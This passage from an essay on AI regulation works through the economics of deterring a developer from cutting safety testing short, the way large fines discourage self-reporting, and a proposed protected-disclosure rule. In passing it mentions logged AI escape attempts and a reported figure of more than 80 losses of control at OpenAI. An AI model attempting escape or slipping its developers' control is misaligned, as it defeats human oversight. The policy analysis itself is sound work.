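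Maximum fines are rare, though. Microsoft's fine over the missing browser screen was about a tenth of the legal maximum. A tenth of the AI Act's maximum would be $60 million, and half of that is $30 million, which equals the company's gain. A small change in the odds or the timing would make the breach profitable.

California's penalties remain too small to deter the company even if it repeats the violation. If it cuts testing short for four models, the chance that it pays at least once rises to 94% (1 − 0.5⁴), but it gains $120 million and expects to pay only $2 million. Even if it were caught every time and the penalty doubled with each violation, from $1 million to $8 million, it would pay $15 million in total. Counting each missing day of testing as a separate violation would raise the maximum penalty for one model to only $7 million.

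An injunction can cost a company more than a fine. If a court took the model off the market for the seven working days that the testers missed, and a day of sales was worth as much later as at launch, the company would lose the whole $30 million. At a 50% chance of suspension, the expected loss is $15 million, so the breach would still be profitable. To deter the breach, the suspension would have to last at least 14 working days. The court would also have to act quickly, because the company would lose almost nothing if it had already replaced the model.

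Delay weakens fines too. At an interest rate of 10%, a $60 million fine that arrives a year later is worth about $54.5 million today. The expected cost falls to $27.3 million, so the breach that was narrowly unprofitable becomes profitable. A three-year delay would reduce the present value of even the maximum EU fine to $451 million.

Damage to the company's reputation could outweigh all of this. Losing 1% of its revenue for a year would cost the company $200 million. If half of that was profit, a 50% chance of the loss would make the expected loss $50 million, enough to deter the breach without any fine. But customers would have to hear about the missing days, believe the accusation and care about it. Many customers probably won't if the company can answer that the text was ambiguous and that its rivals have the same problem.

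For this company, then, the penalty needs to be at least $60 million, or 0.3% of revenue, if half of all breaches are caught, and more if payment is delayed. Legislators could raise the penalty or the chance of catching a breach. A higher chance of being caught also makes companies more willing to report themselves.

### Why heavy penalties can discourage candour

Now suppose the company cut the testing short by accident. The testers' accounts stopped working after eight days, nobody noticed until the model was on sale, and there is a 10% chance that an outsider will ever find out. If the company reports the mistake, it pays the full penalty of $600 million, whereas the expected penalty for keeping quiet is $60 million. An honest company might report anyway, but its lawyers will know that keeping quiet saves an expected $540 million.

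Raising the penalty increases the incentive to stay silent. At $1.2 billion, the company saves $1.08 billion by not reporting, instead of $540 million. For reporting to be cheaper, the penalty for a company that reports itself must be less than *p* times the full penalty, where *p* is the chance of discovery. With a 10% chance, that means a discount of more than 90%. With a 50% chance, a discount of just over 50% is enough. Inspection and leniency therefore work best together, which fits Short and Toffel's findings on industrial plants.

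Heavy penalties can also discourage a company from looking for problems. A developer that logs every escape attempt creates evidence against itself, while one with poor monitoring can truthfully say that it knows of none. Other companies could draw this lesson from the California case, in which OpenAI itself provided the figure of more than 80 losses of control. According to NPR, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta then used the figure against the company, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

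California was already investigating OpenAI and accuses it of withholding most of what it knows, so the state's lawsuit shouldn't be read as punishment for honesty. Still, the lawsuit is unlikely to lead a rival that has never counted its own incidents to start.

A rule on protected disclosure could reduce the problem:

> A developer that reports a breach within five working days of discovering it, and before anyone else has raised it with the regulator, shall pay one twentieth of the penalty otherwise due. To qualify, it must give the regulator all relevant records and correct the fault within 30 days. The reduction does not apply if senior managers knew of the breach before it happened, or if the developer has reported the same fault in the past three years. A developer that knowingly conceals a breach shall pay double the penalty otherwise due. Failing to keep the required records is a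 separate breach. Nothing here limits claims by people harmed by a breach.

In the example, the company has a clear reason to report. Reporting would now cost it $30 million, while staying silent would cost an expected $120 million (a 10% chance of discovery times a $1.2 billion penalty for concealment).

The discount must exclude breaches that managers knew about because the discounted penalty is no more than the $30 million the company gained. Without this exclusion, a company could cut testing short on purpose, report it within the week and break even. The limit on repeated faults stops a company from letting the testers' accounts fail with every model. The line about records stops a company from benefiting by not looking for breaches.

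The discount for self-reporting works only because the full penalty is so large, so a legislature that wants to offer leniency must first set a penalty that companies would want to avoid. The same discount would reduce SB 53's maximum penalty from $1 million to $50,000, and neither sum would influence a decision worth $30 million.

Thirty days is enough to correct this fault, since the testers can finish their remaining seven days in less than two weeks. In the meantime, the regulator could require the company to limit the model to uses the testers have already examined. A fault such as weak protection of model weights might take many months to fix, so the company would need a schedule with interim safeguards instead of a single deadline.

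Employees need separate protection, because an engineer who finds the failed accounts may work for a manager who would rather take the 10% risk. The five working days should therefore start when any employee reports the fault internally, not when senior managers decide they have "discovered" it. If the company does nothing in that time, the engineer should be able to go to the regulator without losing their job.
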